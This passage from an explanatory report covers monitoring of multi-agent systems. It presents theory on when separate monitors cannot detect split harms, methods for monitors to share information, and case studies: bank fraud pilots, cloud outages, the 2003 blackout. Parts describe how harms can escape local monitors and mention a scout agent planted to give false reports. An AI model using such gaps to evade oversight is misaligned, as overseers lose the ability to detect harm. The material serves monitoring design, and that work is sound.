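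The puzzle becomes a monitoring problem if agent A picks tiles and logs their numbers while agent B writes out their letters. In a good run agent B writes the top words, and in a bad run it writes the bottom words. With the two tiles above, both runs leave the records "1, 2" and "a, b, c", so the judge cannot tell them apart. An algorithm that could always determine whether the records are enough to distinguish good runs from bad ones would also solve the puzzle.

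The judge here cannot tell the order of events across the two logs. Agent B writes one letter before agent A picks tile 2 in the good run, and two in the bad run. A single timeline, built from synchronised clocks for instance, would show the difference. A company that collects every agent's logs but cannot put them on a common timeline may therefore still lack the evidence it needs to detect the harm.

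Letting monitors communicate during the run does not always make the question easier. *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable* (Sengupta and Tripakis, 2002) gives a similar result for fault diagnosis when monitors exchange their observations but messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

A newer result concerns monitors that each send only one bit. In the backup server example, one bit is enough if each monitor reports its agent's slot and the centre raises an alarm when the reports match. Simpler rules do worse. For example, if each monitor flags the early slot and the centre raises an alarm only when both flag it, there are no false alarms, but the company catches only the early clashes, which are half of the total.

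*Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) proves that when a centre's verdict depends on whether two monitors' one-bit reports differ, no algorithm can determine for every system whether suitable reports exist. The proof starts from another problem that no algorithm can solve in every case, which is whether a given set of replacement rules can turn one word into another. It constructs a system in which the two monitors' bits must agree for any two words that are one replacement apart, but must differ for the starting word and the target. Such bits exist exactly when no chain of replacements connects those two words. The corresponding question is decidable when the centre raises an alarm if either monitor does, or only if both do.

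Monitors can still work on a particular system even though the general question is undecidable. The backup servers are easy to analyse by hand, and if runs have a maximum length, a program can in principle compare every pair of runs. *Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) also shows that the question about complete records becomes decidable if two neighbouring events can happen in either order whenever no single monitor records both. Engineers cannot rely on a general-purpose tool to certify any division of monitoring they choose, so they have to restrict the design or check each case.

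### Secrets that leak when agents are connected

Some confidentiality requirements can hold for each agent separately but fail when the agents are connected. The security researcher Daryl McCullough published an example in the 1980s that works roughly as follows. Agent A receives confidential messages from clients and exchanges confidential messages with agent B. At the end of the day, each agent publishes only whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even. Each also sends a random number of messages, chosen so that "odd" and "even" are equally likely whatever it received, so neither report by itself reveals anything about the messages that came in.

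But every message between the two agents counts once in each total. Suppose they exchange 6 messages and clients send 3 to agent A. Agent A counts 9 and publishes "odd", while agent B counts 6 and publishes "even". If clients had sent 4 messages, both agents would have published "even". Anyone who compares the two reports can therefore tell whether the clients sent an odd number. If only one client could have written that day, and at most once, they can tell whether that client did.

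Connecting the agents leaks the secret because it removes the alternative explanation that kept the secret safe. Bollig calls a secret event opaque if, whenever it occurs, the observer's record also fits a run in which it did not. Agent A's "odd" fits both 3 client messages with 6 others and 4 client messages with 5 others. Agent B's "even" rules out the second combination.

Removing possible runs cannot break a safety property, because every remaining run still satisfies it. Safety properties therefore suit separate checking better than secrecy does. John McLean pointed out in the 1990s that confidentiality properties of this kind are neither safety nor liveness properties, so Abadi and Lamport's composition theorem does not cover them. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a system's whole set of possible runs. Some hyperproperties,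 including opacity, cannot be checked one run at a time.

McCullough also defined a stricter confidentiality property, restrictiveness, which does hold for a connected system if each of its parts has it. But a monitor that searches agent A's output for confidential content would find one harmless word a day, and could not recognise the leak without knowing what agent B publishes and how the two agents are connected.

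Confidentiality also limits monitoring. Bollig describes opacity, which requires that an observer never learn of an event, as the dual of diagnosis, which requires that the observer eventually learn of it. If a company prevents a monitor from learning a client's secret, the monitor cannot detect a harm whose only sign is that secret.

### Harms that leave local traces

The backup servers are an extreme case, because the fault leaves each agent's behaviour unchanged. Many real harms are easier to detect. The copied cheating, the jammed job queue and much of the Hugging Face attack all left evidence in individual agents' records. A low success rate for separate monitors therefore doesn't prove that a harm is undetectable in principle, since the monitors may just be poor.

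The theorems are also hard to apply directly to AI agents. Fault diagnosis and assume-guarantee proofs need an exact model of the system, and nobody has one for a language model. The total variation bound needs no such model, but it requires estimates of how often each view occurs with and without the harm, and there may be few harmful cases to learn from. For now, the results are more useful for identifying risky designs than for calculating detection rates. Separate monitors may have no usable evidence of a harm that depends on whether two agents' actions match, on the total of their actions, or on the order of events recorded in different logs.

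A monitor with a wider view could detect more harms, but it may still miss many of them. A monitor that received both agents' maintenance slots but checked only whether each job finished on time would miss every double outage. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that monitors that see only single pieces of a harm fail when every piece looks ordinary, and that a wider view helps only if it shows the harm in a form the monitor can recognise.

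## How much must monitors tell one another?

When a harm depends only on a total, monitors can detect it by exchanging a few dozen short messages, even if the agents have acted thousands of times. They need to share more when the harm depends on which events happened at the same moment, and more still when it depends on what the agents' work means. Sharing helps only as far as it makes harmful cases look different from harmless ones, a difference measured by the total variation distance. Monitors could often share enough to detect the harm, but confidentiality prevents it.

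### The price of silence

The ten teams that share a database can keep it safe without communicating if each stays under 10 requests a second. But suppose one team needs 30 requests a second and the other nine need only 5 each. The total is 30 + 9 × 5 = 75, and the database can serve 100. The busy team's monitor detects only that the team has exceeded its limit, so it raises a false alarm. A gate would hold back two-thirds of the team's requests even though the database could serve them.

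If the monitors can communicate, the quiet teams can lend their spare capacity. Each lowers its limit from 10 to 7, which frees 9 × 3 = 27 requests a second, and the busy team's limit rises to 37. The limits still add up to 100, so the database is as safe as before. The quiet teams must lower their limits first, or the total would briefly reach 127.

This takes few messages, since a monitor has to send one only when its team's needs change. It also reveals little, because the other teams learn that one team is busy but not what its agents are doing.

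### Counting towards a shared limit

Some limits apply to a running total, such as a month's spending. Suppose ten teams buy data under one contract that allows 8,000 calls a day, and an overseer wants a warning after the total passes 7,200 but before it reaches 8,000. If every monitor reported every call, the overseer would receive more than 7,200 messages before knowing that the total had passed 7,200.

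Most of those messages are unnecessary. The 2012 slides *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* point out that the total cannot reach a threshold τ until at least one of the k sites has counted τ/k events. In this example, nobody needs to report anything until some team has made 800 calls.

*Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) gives a method in which monitors report smaller increases as the total approaches the threshold. Each monitor sends a one-bit signal whenever its team's count has grown by a set step, which starts at τ/2k, or 400 calls in this example. After every k signals, a coordinator tells all the monitors to halve the step. Calls that a monitor has not yet reported count toward its next signal.

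| Round | Step | Calls reported by the end of the round | Highest possible total at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4,000 | 7,591 |
| 2 | 200 | 6,000 | 7,791 |
| 3 | 100 | 7,000 | 7,891 |
| 4 | 50 | 7,500 | 7,941 |

The last column allows for unreported calls. At the end of round 1, the team that sent the tenth signal has no unreported calls, and each of the other nine has made at most 399 calls since its last signal, so the total is at most 4,000 + 9 × 399 = 7,591. After round 4 the coordinator can place the total between 7,500 and 7,941, and it raises the warning. By then the monitors have sent 40 signals and the coordinator 30 notices of a new round, 70 messages in all.

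In general the method needs O(k log 1/ε) bits, where ε is the permitted error as a fraction of the threshold, 0.1 in the example. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so a limit of 8 million calls would also take 70 messages. Cormode and colleagues prove that any method without random choices needs at least on the order of k log(1/εk) bits, so no such method can improve on theirs by much. If the overseer accepts a small chance of error, monitors can send signals at random. The number of bits then depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of monitors, which would suit a swarm with thousands of agents.

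The method assumes that the count never falls. This is true of the number of calls made in a day but not of the load on a database, for which adjustable limits work better. The method also makes no allowance for slow messages, so a real system would need a margin for calls made while a signal is on its way.

Detecting some harms takes more than a simple sum. If ten teams each email the same customer once, every team's record looks normal, but the customer receives ten emails. To detect this, the coordinator could square the number of emails each customer received and add up the results. The total is 10² = 100 if one customer received all ten emails, and 10 × 1² = 10 if ten customers received one each. The best method that Cormode and colleagues found for tracking this total requires much more communication than a simple sum. When there are many monitors, the amount of communication grows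 roughly with the square of their number.

### Reading the figures at the same moment

Adding up figures can give a wrong total if the monitors read them at different times. Suppose teams A and B each have a limit of 10 requests a second, and A lends 4 to B. Reading A's limit before the loan and B's after it gives 10 + 14 = 24, while reading B's before and A's after gives 10 + 6 = 16. The true total, including any loan in transit, is 20 throughout.

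*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes the same error with a single token that two processes pass back and forth, which a badly timed record can show twice or not at all. The paper's remedy needs no common clock:

1. One process records its own state. It then sends a marker to every process it can message, before it sends them anything else.
2. When a process receives its first marker, it records its own state, notes that nothing was in transit from the sender, and sends out markers of its own.
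3. When a process that has already recorded its state receives a marker from another sender, it lists the messages that arrived from that sender in the meantime as having been in transit.

Suppose A sends the loan and then records its limit as 6. Messages arrive in the order sent, so the loan reaches B before A's marker. If B has not yet recorded its limit when the loan arrives, it records 14, and the total is 6 + 14 = 20. If B has already recorded 10, it lists the loan as in transit, and the total is 6 + 10 + 4 = 20.

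Agents can keep working during a snapshot, but the snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at one instant. Chandy and Lamport therefore use snapshots to detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true. Two agents that are each waiting for the other's reply will stay stuck, so any later snapshot will show the deadlock. But two backup servers could be down together for an hour and recover before the next snapshot, which would then miss the outage.

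### Searching the logs for a brief harm

Monitors have to keep searchable logs to catch a brief harm. Without a common clock, the searcher often can't tell which entries in different logs were simultaneous. With ten agents and 100 entries per agent, there are up to 100¹⁰ (a hundred billion billion) ways to combine one entry from each log.

Craig Chase and Vijay Garg proved in the 1990s that deciding whether a condition could have held at some moment in a run is, in general, NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. To see why the problem is this hard, suppose each agent changes one setting from "off" to "on" at an unknown time, without contacting the others. Any combination of settings could then have existed at some moment. Deciding whether one of those combinations satisfies a given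 logical formula is an NP-complete problem called satisfiability.

The search is easy when the condition joins local ones with "and", such as "server A is down *and* server B is down". Each monitor reports only the periods when its own server was down, and a coordinator compares the first period from each. If A's first period ended before B's first began, it can't overlap with any of B's later periods either, so the coordinator discards it and moves on to A's next one. Every step either finds a possible overlap or discards a period, so with ten servers that were each down 100 times, the coordinator discards at most 1,000 periods.

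Accurate clocks remove most of the difficulty, because a program can then replay events in their true order and check any condition at each step. For a company that controls all its agents, synchronising their clocks is probably the cheapest way to improve its monitoring.

### Monitors that pass on what they cannot settle

Monitors can also check a rule about the whole system without a coordinator. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives the example of a car that should warn its driver if it is moving fast and someone has not fastened their seat belt. Different components measure the speed, the pressure on each seat and the state of each belt, and the car's internal network is too busy to carry every reading to one place.

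In their method, every monitor starts with the whole rule, written in temporal logic. At each step it fills in the parts it can observe and simplifies what remains. If it cannot settle the most urgent remaining part, it sends the simplified rule to a monitor that can. Suppose three monitors must detect when three conditions, each visible to a different monitor, all hold. In the paper's example, the conditions all hold at step 1, and two of the monitors detect this at step 3, after two more rounds of messages. Bauer and Falcone prove that with n components, some monitor always reaches the verdict a central monitor would, at most n steps later.

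In simulations of systems with three components, separate monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as a central design needed when the rules were randomly generated. For common types of rule, they sent 4% to 22% as many. On average, they reached a verdict about half a step later than the central design.

The real saving may be smaller, because the central design in the comparison sent a message from every component at every step, even if nothing had changed. The comparison also counted messages without regard to their length, and a partly simplified rule can be much longer than a sensor reading. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018) describes a later version of the software that limits how long these rules grow. Both the method and its guarantee assume that every message arrives by the next step, which is realistic inside a car but much less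 so between agents at different companies.

### Banks that each see part of the money

The most detailed evidence on how much separate monitors gain by sharing information comes from work on money laundering. Each bank monitors its own customers, but laundered money often passes through accounts at several banks, so each bank sees only part of the trail. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tested remedies in two projects.

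The first, described in the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), used two months of invented payments between 155,250 people and businesses, with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The team added laundering schemes based on known patterns and compared several ways to detect them. It also used technology to protect customers' privacy in the arrangements that shared data or training.

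| Arrangement | What leaves each bank | Launderers found |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% |
| Each bank alone, machine learning | Nothing | More than 50% |
| One pool per country | Protected payment data | About 60% |
| One pool per country, with models trained jointly across borders | Protected payment data, within the country | About 70% |
| One pool for all countries | Protected payment data | About 75% |
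| Joint training only | Updates to a shared model | 60–70% |

The project's best-known result is that banks can detect three times as many launderers by sharing information. That figure compares an international pool that uses machine learning with banks that work alone and use fixed rules, so it combines the effects of two changes. Banks that switched to machine learning without sharing would already find more than twice as many launderers. Sharing accounts for the rest of the improvement, raising the detection rate from somewhat over 50% to 75%.

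Training monitors together makes each one better at detection, but each still sees only part of the evidence. When the banks trained jointly, they learned from one another what laundering looks like, but each still examined only its own payments. They found more launderers than banks working alone, but often missed the links between those launderers. Joint training produced 40% fewer false alarms than fixed rules, about the same reduction as machine learning at separate banks. The international pool produced 80% fewer.

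The second project, Hertha, tested a more modest kind of sharing. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, the team simulated 308 million payments between 1.8 million accounts at eight banks. The payment system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only each payment's time, amount and purpose, and a code for each account. Each bank knew who its customers were and could also see their cash and card use.

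When each party flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, the banks alone found 44% of the illicit ones and the operator alone found 39%. The operator did slightly worse because its view, though wider, contained less detail. When the operator sent the banks a risk score for each account, the banks found 49%. For types of scheme absent from the training data, the share they found rose from 33% to 41%. The scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at several banks, and much less with those that mixed cash and other payment methods.

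Each bank's model also had to use past cases to learn when the operator's score was useful. This worked better than taking the higher of the two risk scores for each account, but it requires the banks to keep telling the operator which flagged accounts turned out to be illicit.

The BIS Innovation Hub calls Hertha's gain "material, but small". Aurora's gain was probably larger because its schemes were designed to run through many accounts and because it pooled the payments themselves, not just scores. Neither result shows how sharing would work with real payments, since experts wrote the schemes that the models had to find. The BIS Innovation Hub plans a second phase of Aurora meant to include real-world tests, according to its *Project Aurora* page, last updated in July 2025. The detection rates also don't apply to AI agents, because their accidents are not deliberately hidden.

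### Monitors that have to persuade each other

Monitors that count events or check formal rules interpret each other's messages exactly. Monitors built on language models may have to explain what they noticed and convince others that it matters. Anthropic tested a similar skill in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts everyone knew favoured the worse option, but facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

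Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups built on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence but the groups failed to pool it. Anthropic compares this with studies of people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows and either keep quiet about what only they know or give way once the group seems to agree.

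For divided monitoring, this suggests sending the relevant records to one monitor instead of having several discuss their conclusions. It is also a reason to avoid majority votes when evidence is split, because the only monitor with the decisive fact can be outvoted by others that honestly report seeing nothing wrong.

The experiment did not involve monitors, however. The agents chose between two stated options using a short list of facts, whereas a monitor has to find a few relevant events in long logs and decide whether there is a problem at all. Anthropic also arranged the facts to mislead the group, so the failure rates may be much higher than in ordinary work. A single reader scored nearly perfectly, but on material that one model could easily read at once, and a large swarm's logs would be too long for that.

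A central monitor must also handle false reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent made decisions from the partly overlapping reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes gave false information. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would not solve both problems. A sceptical monitor is less likely to believe a false report, but also less likely to believe the only other monitor that has noticed a real problem.

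### Adding figures without revealing them

Confidentiality required by suppliers or by law is probably the greatest obstacle to sharing information between monitors. Private aggregation partly addresses this by letting several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another the underlying figures.

A simple version works for totals. Suppose teams A, B and C send 30, 20 and 25 requests a second. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one team adds to its report and the other subtracts. A and B choose 412, A and C choose 95, and B and C choose 230.

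- **A** reports 30 + 412 + 95 = 537.
- **B** reports 20 − 412 + 230 = −162.
- **C** reports 25 − 95 − 230 = −300.

The random numbers cancel when someone adds the reports, so the sum is 537 − 162 − 300 = 75, the true total. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a single report reveals practically nothing about that team's load.

The total can still reveal a monitor's figure. If A and B compare their figures, they can subtract them from 75 and learn C's. If A is missing one day and the other two loads are unchanged, the drop in the total reveals A's load. The method also can't detect a wrong figure. If one monitor stalls before it reports, its random numbers don't cancel and the sum is meaningless.

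Each team could also add random noise to its own figure. With ten teams and noise that has a standard deviation of 3, the total has an error of about 3 × √10 ≈ 9.5, or almost 10% of a limit of 100. With 1,000 teams and a limit of 10,000, the error is about 95, or less than 1% of the limit. Noise therefore protects large groups with less loss of accuracy than small ones.

Searching for unknown patterns is much harder to do privately than adding numbers. The Aurora team first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, but the encrypted payments became too large to process. It then encrypted only the details that identified people and added noise to the rest. With this protection, the international pool found about 75% of launderers, compared with about 80% without it, so it kept most of its benefit.

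The protection was also incomplete. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that anyone with the key could identify the people behind the encrypted details, that outside information could help someone recover what the noise hides, and that updates to a shared model can leak the data used to train it. It did not test secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes the three teams' sum.

Private aggregation also requires the parties to decide in advance what to calculate. Teams that privately add up their database loads will detect an overload, but not ten emails to the same customer. A total that is too high also does not show which team could most easily cut back. So the teams need to agree in advance who may ask for the separate figures, and at what total.

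## What went wrong when computer systems, power grids and banks had divided supervision?

In these systems, divided supervision tended to fail where one supervisor's responsibility ended and another's began. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a computer damaged files between two network links, each with its own check. At Amazon, one automatic process deleted network addresses that another had just put into use. In Ohio in 2003, two grid coordinators each had part of the evidence that a regional network was failing. No regulator was responsible for the whole of BCCI, an international bank that collapsed in 1991. Ordinary errors contributed to most of these failures, sometimes more than divided supervision did. There is little evidence on how well the remedies worked.

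### Files damaged between two checks

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the M.I.T. case. Gateways, which are computers that pass data from one network to the next, connected several local networks. To catch errors, the system attached a checksum to each packet of data on each link. A checksum is a short number calculated from the data that almost always changes if the data changes.

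One gateway developed an intermittent fault. About once in every million bytes, it swapped two bytes while copying data from its input memory to its output memory. The checks missed this for a simple reason:

1. A packet arrived at the gateway with a correct checksum.
2. The gateway swapped two bytes while copying the packet.
3. The next link's checksum was calculated from the damaged packet.
4. The next computer found that the packet matched its checksum, and accepted it.

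This was a coverage gap, because no check covered the data while it was inside a gateway. Application programmers knew about the checksums and assumed these made the whole route reliable, so they added no checks of their own.

The same files crossed the gateway many times, so even one error in a million bytes added up. If the errors were independent, a file of 50,000 bytes had about a 5% chance of damage on each trip and a 63% chance over 20 trips. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them with old listings by hand to find the errors.

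Saltzer and colleagues drew a general principle from cases like this, which they called the end-to-end argument. Some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection. For a file transfer to be safe, the receiving computer should read the finished copy back from its own disk, calculate a checksum and return it to the sender. If the checksum differs from the original's, the sender tries again. This catches errors made by a disk, a gateway or software, even errors nobody anticipated. A more reliable network reduces the number of retries but doesn't affect whether the final copy is correct.

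The argument also applies to receipts and duplicates. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt to the sender when a message reached its destination computer. These receipts were of little use to applications, which needed to know whether that computer had acted on the message. A network can also remove duplicate messages that it created, but it can't remove a request that an impatient user has repeated, because the repeat looks like a new request. Similarly, a monitor that checks every hand-off between agents could confirm that each order arrived intact but miss that two agents had ordered the same part.

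Local checks are still useful. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time, but a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. A network that relied only on a final check would have to resend long files again and again. A final check also can't show where an error occurred.

Saltzer and colleagues give no figures on how well end-to-end checks worked at M.I.T. The case for these checks rests on logic, because comparing the finished copy with the original reveals almost any damage, whatever caused it. But the comparison requires an original, which a report written jointly by ten agents doesn't have. It also requires trustworthy programs at the ends. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* treats trust as an important criterion for deciding whether a function belongs at the ends or in the network between them. Saltzer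 and colleagues had already given an example in which a network encrypts all traffic so that a misbehaving program cannot send out information in readable form. The network has to provide this protection because the program at the end may be the one misbehaving.

### Cloud services that misread each other

Services can also fail when they exchange data perfectly but interpret it differently. In one Google incident, a monitor that had been removed from service reported that Google's user-identification system was using 0 resources. A second system, which sets quotas, treated the 0 as the expected load and cut the identification system's resources. The resulting outage affected YouTube and Gmail.

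Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, call this a cross-system interaction failure. Each system behaves correctly by its own specification, but a discrepancy between the two causes the fault. This is close to split evidence, because a developer who examines either system alone finds nothing wrong. The mismatch appears only when someone compares how each system interprets what passes between them.

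Tang and colleagues read 55 public incident reports to find out how common such failures are: 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 that Amazon had published with a full summary. They attributed 11 of the 55 (20%) to interactions between systems that were each working correctly on their own. These 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services.

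The 20% is a rough estimate. Public reports often omit technical details, so the team had to use its judgement. Cloud companies also usually publish reports only on their most severe incidents. The definition leaves out systems that merely compete for the same hardware, and counting those would raise the share of interaction harms.

To study causes in more detail, the team examined seven widely used open-source systems. They sampled 360 of 1,428 serious issues that mentioned more than one system and found 120 cross-system interaction failures. Of these, 51% concerned the data that systems exchanged, 32% settings and monitoring, and 17% control tasks such as allocating resources.

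Many of the causes were unwritten assumptions. Spark, a data-processing system, required every file size to be zero or more, while the storage system HDFS used −1 to mark a compressed file. Flink, which processes streams of data, requested computing capacity from the resource manager YARN every half second, and its code relied on YARN responding within that time. When YARN took longer, Flink repeated all its outstanding requests and added new ones, until it had sent more than 4,000 and overloaded YARN. The agents that resent two copies of each unanswered database request caused the same kind of runaway growth.

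The developers' own tests rarely covered these interactions. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that parts work together, involved another system that Spark depends on. Even those tests used one fixed version of the other system, which might not be the version a customer runs.

Many repairs were also narrow. In 46 of the 115 cases with a merged fix (40%), developers added a check or an error handler and left the interaction unchanged. Spark's developers, for example, made their program accept −1 as a file size, so any other program that reads compressed files from HDFS could still fail in the same way. In all but one case, developers fixed the system that made the request, not the one that answered it. Flink's developers tried two workarounds over six months before they rewrote how it requests capacity.

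Tang and colleagues tested a better remedy on Spark and the database system Hive. They wrote data through one system's interface, read it back through another's, and compared the results. They found 15 discrepancies in recent versions and reported 13, of which developers had acknowledged nine. This is good evidence that testing systems together finds faults that separate tests miss, but it does not show how many outages such testing would prevent. Eight of the discrepancies depended on settings that developers said users could change.

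The need for such tests is probably growing. Xu and Sun (2024) observe in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that individual cloud components are becoming smaller and simpler while their interactions become more complex and varied.

### Amazon's two automatic processes

In October 2025, two copies of the same program at Amazon together caused a failure that neither could have caused alone. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the failure to the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

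Amazon had divided this work between two programs to make it more robust. The Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of the Enactor ran independently in separate data-centre zones. Each copy picked up the latest plan and applied it to every DynamoDB address, so the service could keep running if one or two copies failed.

Late on 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other:

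1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and began to apply it. It then met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. The second Enactor applied one of these to every address and finished quickly.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check from step 1 was out of date.
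5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The main address no longer led to any machine.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

The evidence was split between the two copies and across time. The first Enactor's check had been correct when it was made, and the second Enactor was right that the plan was old, but neither accounted for the old plan having just come back into use. A second check immediately before the deletion would have prevented the empty address. AWS calls the cause a latent defect, so the design was faulty even though each copy followed its instructions.

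Amazon's engineers identified the address problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. The disruption lasted about 14½ hours because other systems failed while recovering. The software that manages Amazon's rented computers had to renew contact with a very large number of machines at once. So many renewals were waiting that they expired before finishing and returned to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually broke the cycle by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran the software.

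A monitor for Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, then made things worse. This health checker removes faulty machines from service, but some newly started computers had not yet received their network settings, so it sometimes marked healthy machines as faulty. It repeatedly removed and restored them. The extra work slowed the checker, which triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Connection errors eased only after engineers switched off the automatic removal.

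AWS responded by disabling the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to add tests of the recovery process, and to limit incoming work more strictly when queues are long. AWS published its account before completing these fixes, so the account contains no evidence of how well they work.

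### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

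The grid had two levels of supervision. About 140 control areas each balanced supply and demand in their own territory, and 18 reliability coordinators monitored wider regions. The power company FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio, under a coordinator called MISO. Its southern neighbour, American Electric Power (AEP), was under a different coordinator, PJM. The boundary between MISO and PJM was unusually complicated, with control areas from the two sides meeting in 18 places.

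The boundary between the two coordinators mattered from early that afternoon. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate the flow on each line. Its results became unreliable at 12:15 because the model treated a failed line as working. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

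When MISO restarted the automatic runs at about 14:40, the program failed again because another line had gone down. The line was in PJM's area, so MISO did not monitor it. Its loss had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area, but MISO's model couldn't produce a usable result without the line's correct status. A MISO operator mistakenly said that the line was working, and the error was corrected only when someone called PJM at about 15:30. The model was fully automatic again at 16:04, two minutes before the failure spread out of control.

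The table, based on the final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, shows how the evidence was divided.

| Time | Event | What each party knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working | FirstEnergy's operators do not notice, but MISO and AEP still receive accurate data from its grid |
| 14:27 | A line between FirstEnergy and AEP fails briefly | AEP detects this and calls FirstEnergy, whose operators have no alarm and dismiss the report |
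| 15:05 | A first major FirstEnergy line fails | MISO receives a signal from the line's switches but does not recognise it as a line failure until that evening |
| 15:32 | A second major line fails | MISO calls about a possible overload if this line should fail, unaware that it already has. AEP and PJM plan relief for another line without knowing either |
| 15:41 | The line between FirstEnergy and AEP fails for good | AEP tells FirstEnergy at 15:45, and PJM tells MISO at 15:48 |
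| 16:06 | A further major line fails, and the blackout spreads | No one has ordered emergency action |

All three kinds of gap contributed. MISO had a coverage gap because it could not see a line that its model needed. At least four control rooms each held part of the evidence about FirstEnergy's grid, and their staff worked out the situation by telephone. For the last major line, FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of electrical load), while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. This difference may help explain why FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload when PJM called about it at 15:56.

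There were also gaps in responsibility. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for when one of them detected a dangerous condition in the other's area. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO full authority over it, although the Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued orders anyway. When FirstEnergy lost its alarms, no specific procedure required it to warn MISO, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). NERC is the industry body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

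Even so, divided supervision was not the main cause. The Task Force identified four groups of causes, and three mainly concerned FirstEnergy. The company had not studied how vulnerable its system was, its operators did not realise the grid was deteriorating, and it had let trees grow into its lines. With a working alarm system, its own operators would have learned of each failure. FirstEnergy's technical staff even knew the computers running the alarms had crashed, but did not tell the control room. The coordinators were a backup, and the division of work between them helps explain why the backup failed too.

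The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line failed would still have prevented the wider blackout. Those 1,500 megawatts were about 2.4% of the demand eventually affected. AEP and PJM were instead arranging to reduce scheduled power transfers, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes and would have had little effect on the overloaded line.

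The standards then in force might not have been enough even for an attentive operator. Operators must run the grid so that losing any single line or power station doesn't cause a wider failure. After a loss, they had 30 minutes to restore that margin. Just before 15:05, the grid met this standard and could have withstood any one of more than 800 failures. But the second major line failed 26 minutes after the first, when an operator following the rules could still have been making adjustments.

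### Binding standards for the grid

At the time, compliance with NERC's standards was voluntary. NERC could audit a control area but could not make it fix the problems an audit found. The Task Force recommended making the standards mandatory, and the US Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 8 August 2005. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* says the act made violations in the United States subject to penalties, under the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC's *Reliability Explainer* says the act called for one organisation to develop and enforce the rules, a role that NERC then took on.

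The weakness had been known for years. First and Faugust (2025) point out in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that draft bills had already proposed mandatory standards in 1998. None passed until the blackout created enough political pressure.

The evidence that the new rules worked is encouraging but weak. Five years after the blackout, The Electricity Forum's *Grid in better shape than five years ago* reported that NERC's head called a repeat "much less likely", but his own organisation enforced the rules. Officials and consultants in the same article agreed that the grid was better protected, partly because utilities had new monitoring systems, but they also saw significant shortcomings.

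Twenty years later, NERC (2023) still described the 2003 blackout as the largest in North American history, but such events are too rare for this to show much about whether the changes made after 2003 worked. The previous great north-eastern blackout that led to major reforms was in 1965, 38 years earlier. If blackouts of this kind happened at random about once every 38 years, the chance of seeing none in 20 years would be 59% even if nobody had changed anything.

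Mandatory standards did not prevent other kinds of failure. In February 2021, a blackout during cold weather in Texas led to deaths from hypothermia, fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) note in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that NERC is still a self-regulating body and received little lasting public scrutiny afterwards. NERC can have authority over the boundary between two coordinators and still fail to require the right precautions elsewhere.

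### A bank without a supervisor for the whole

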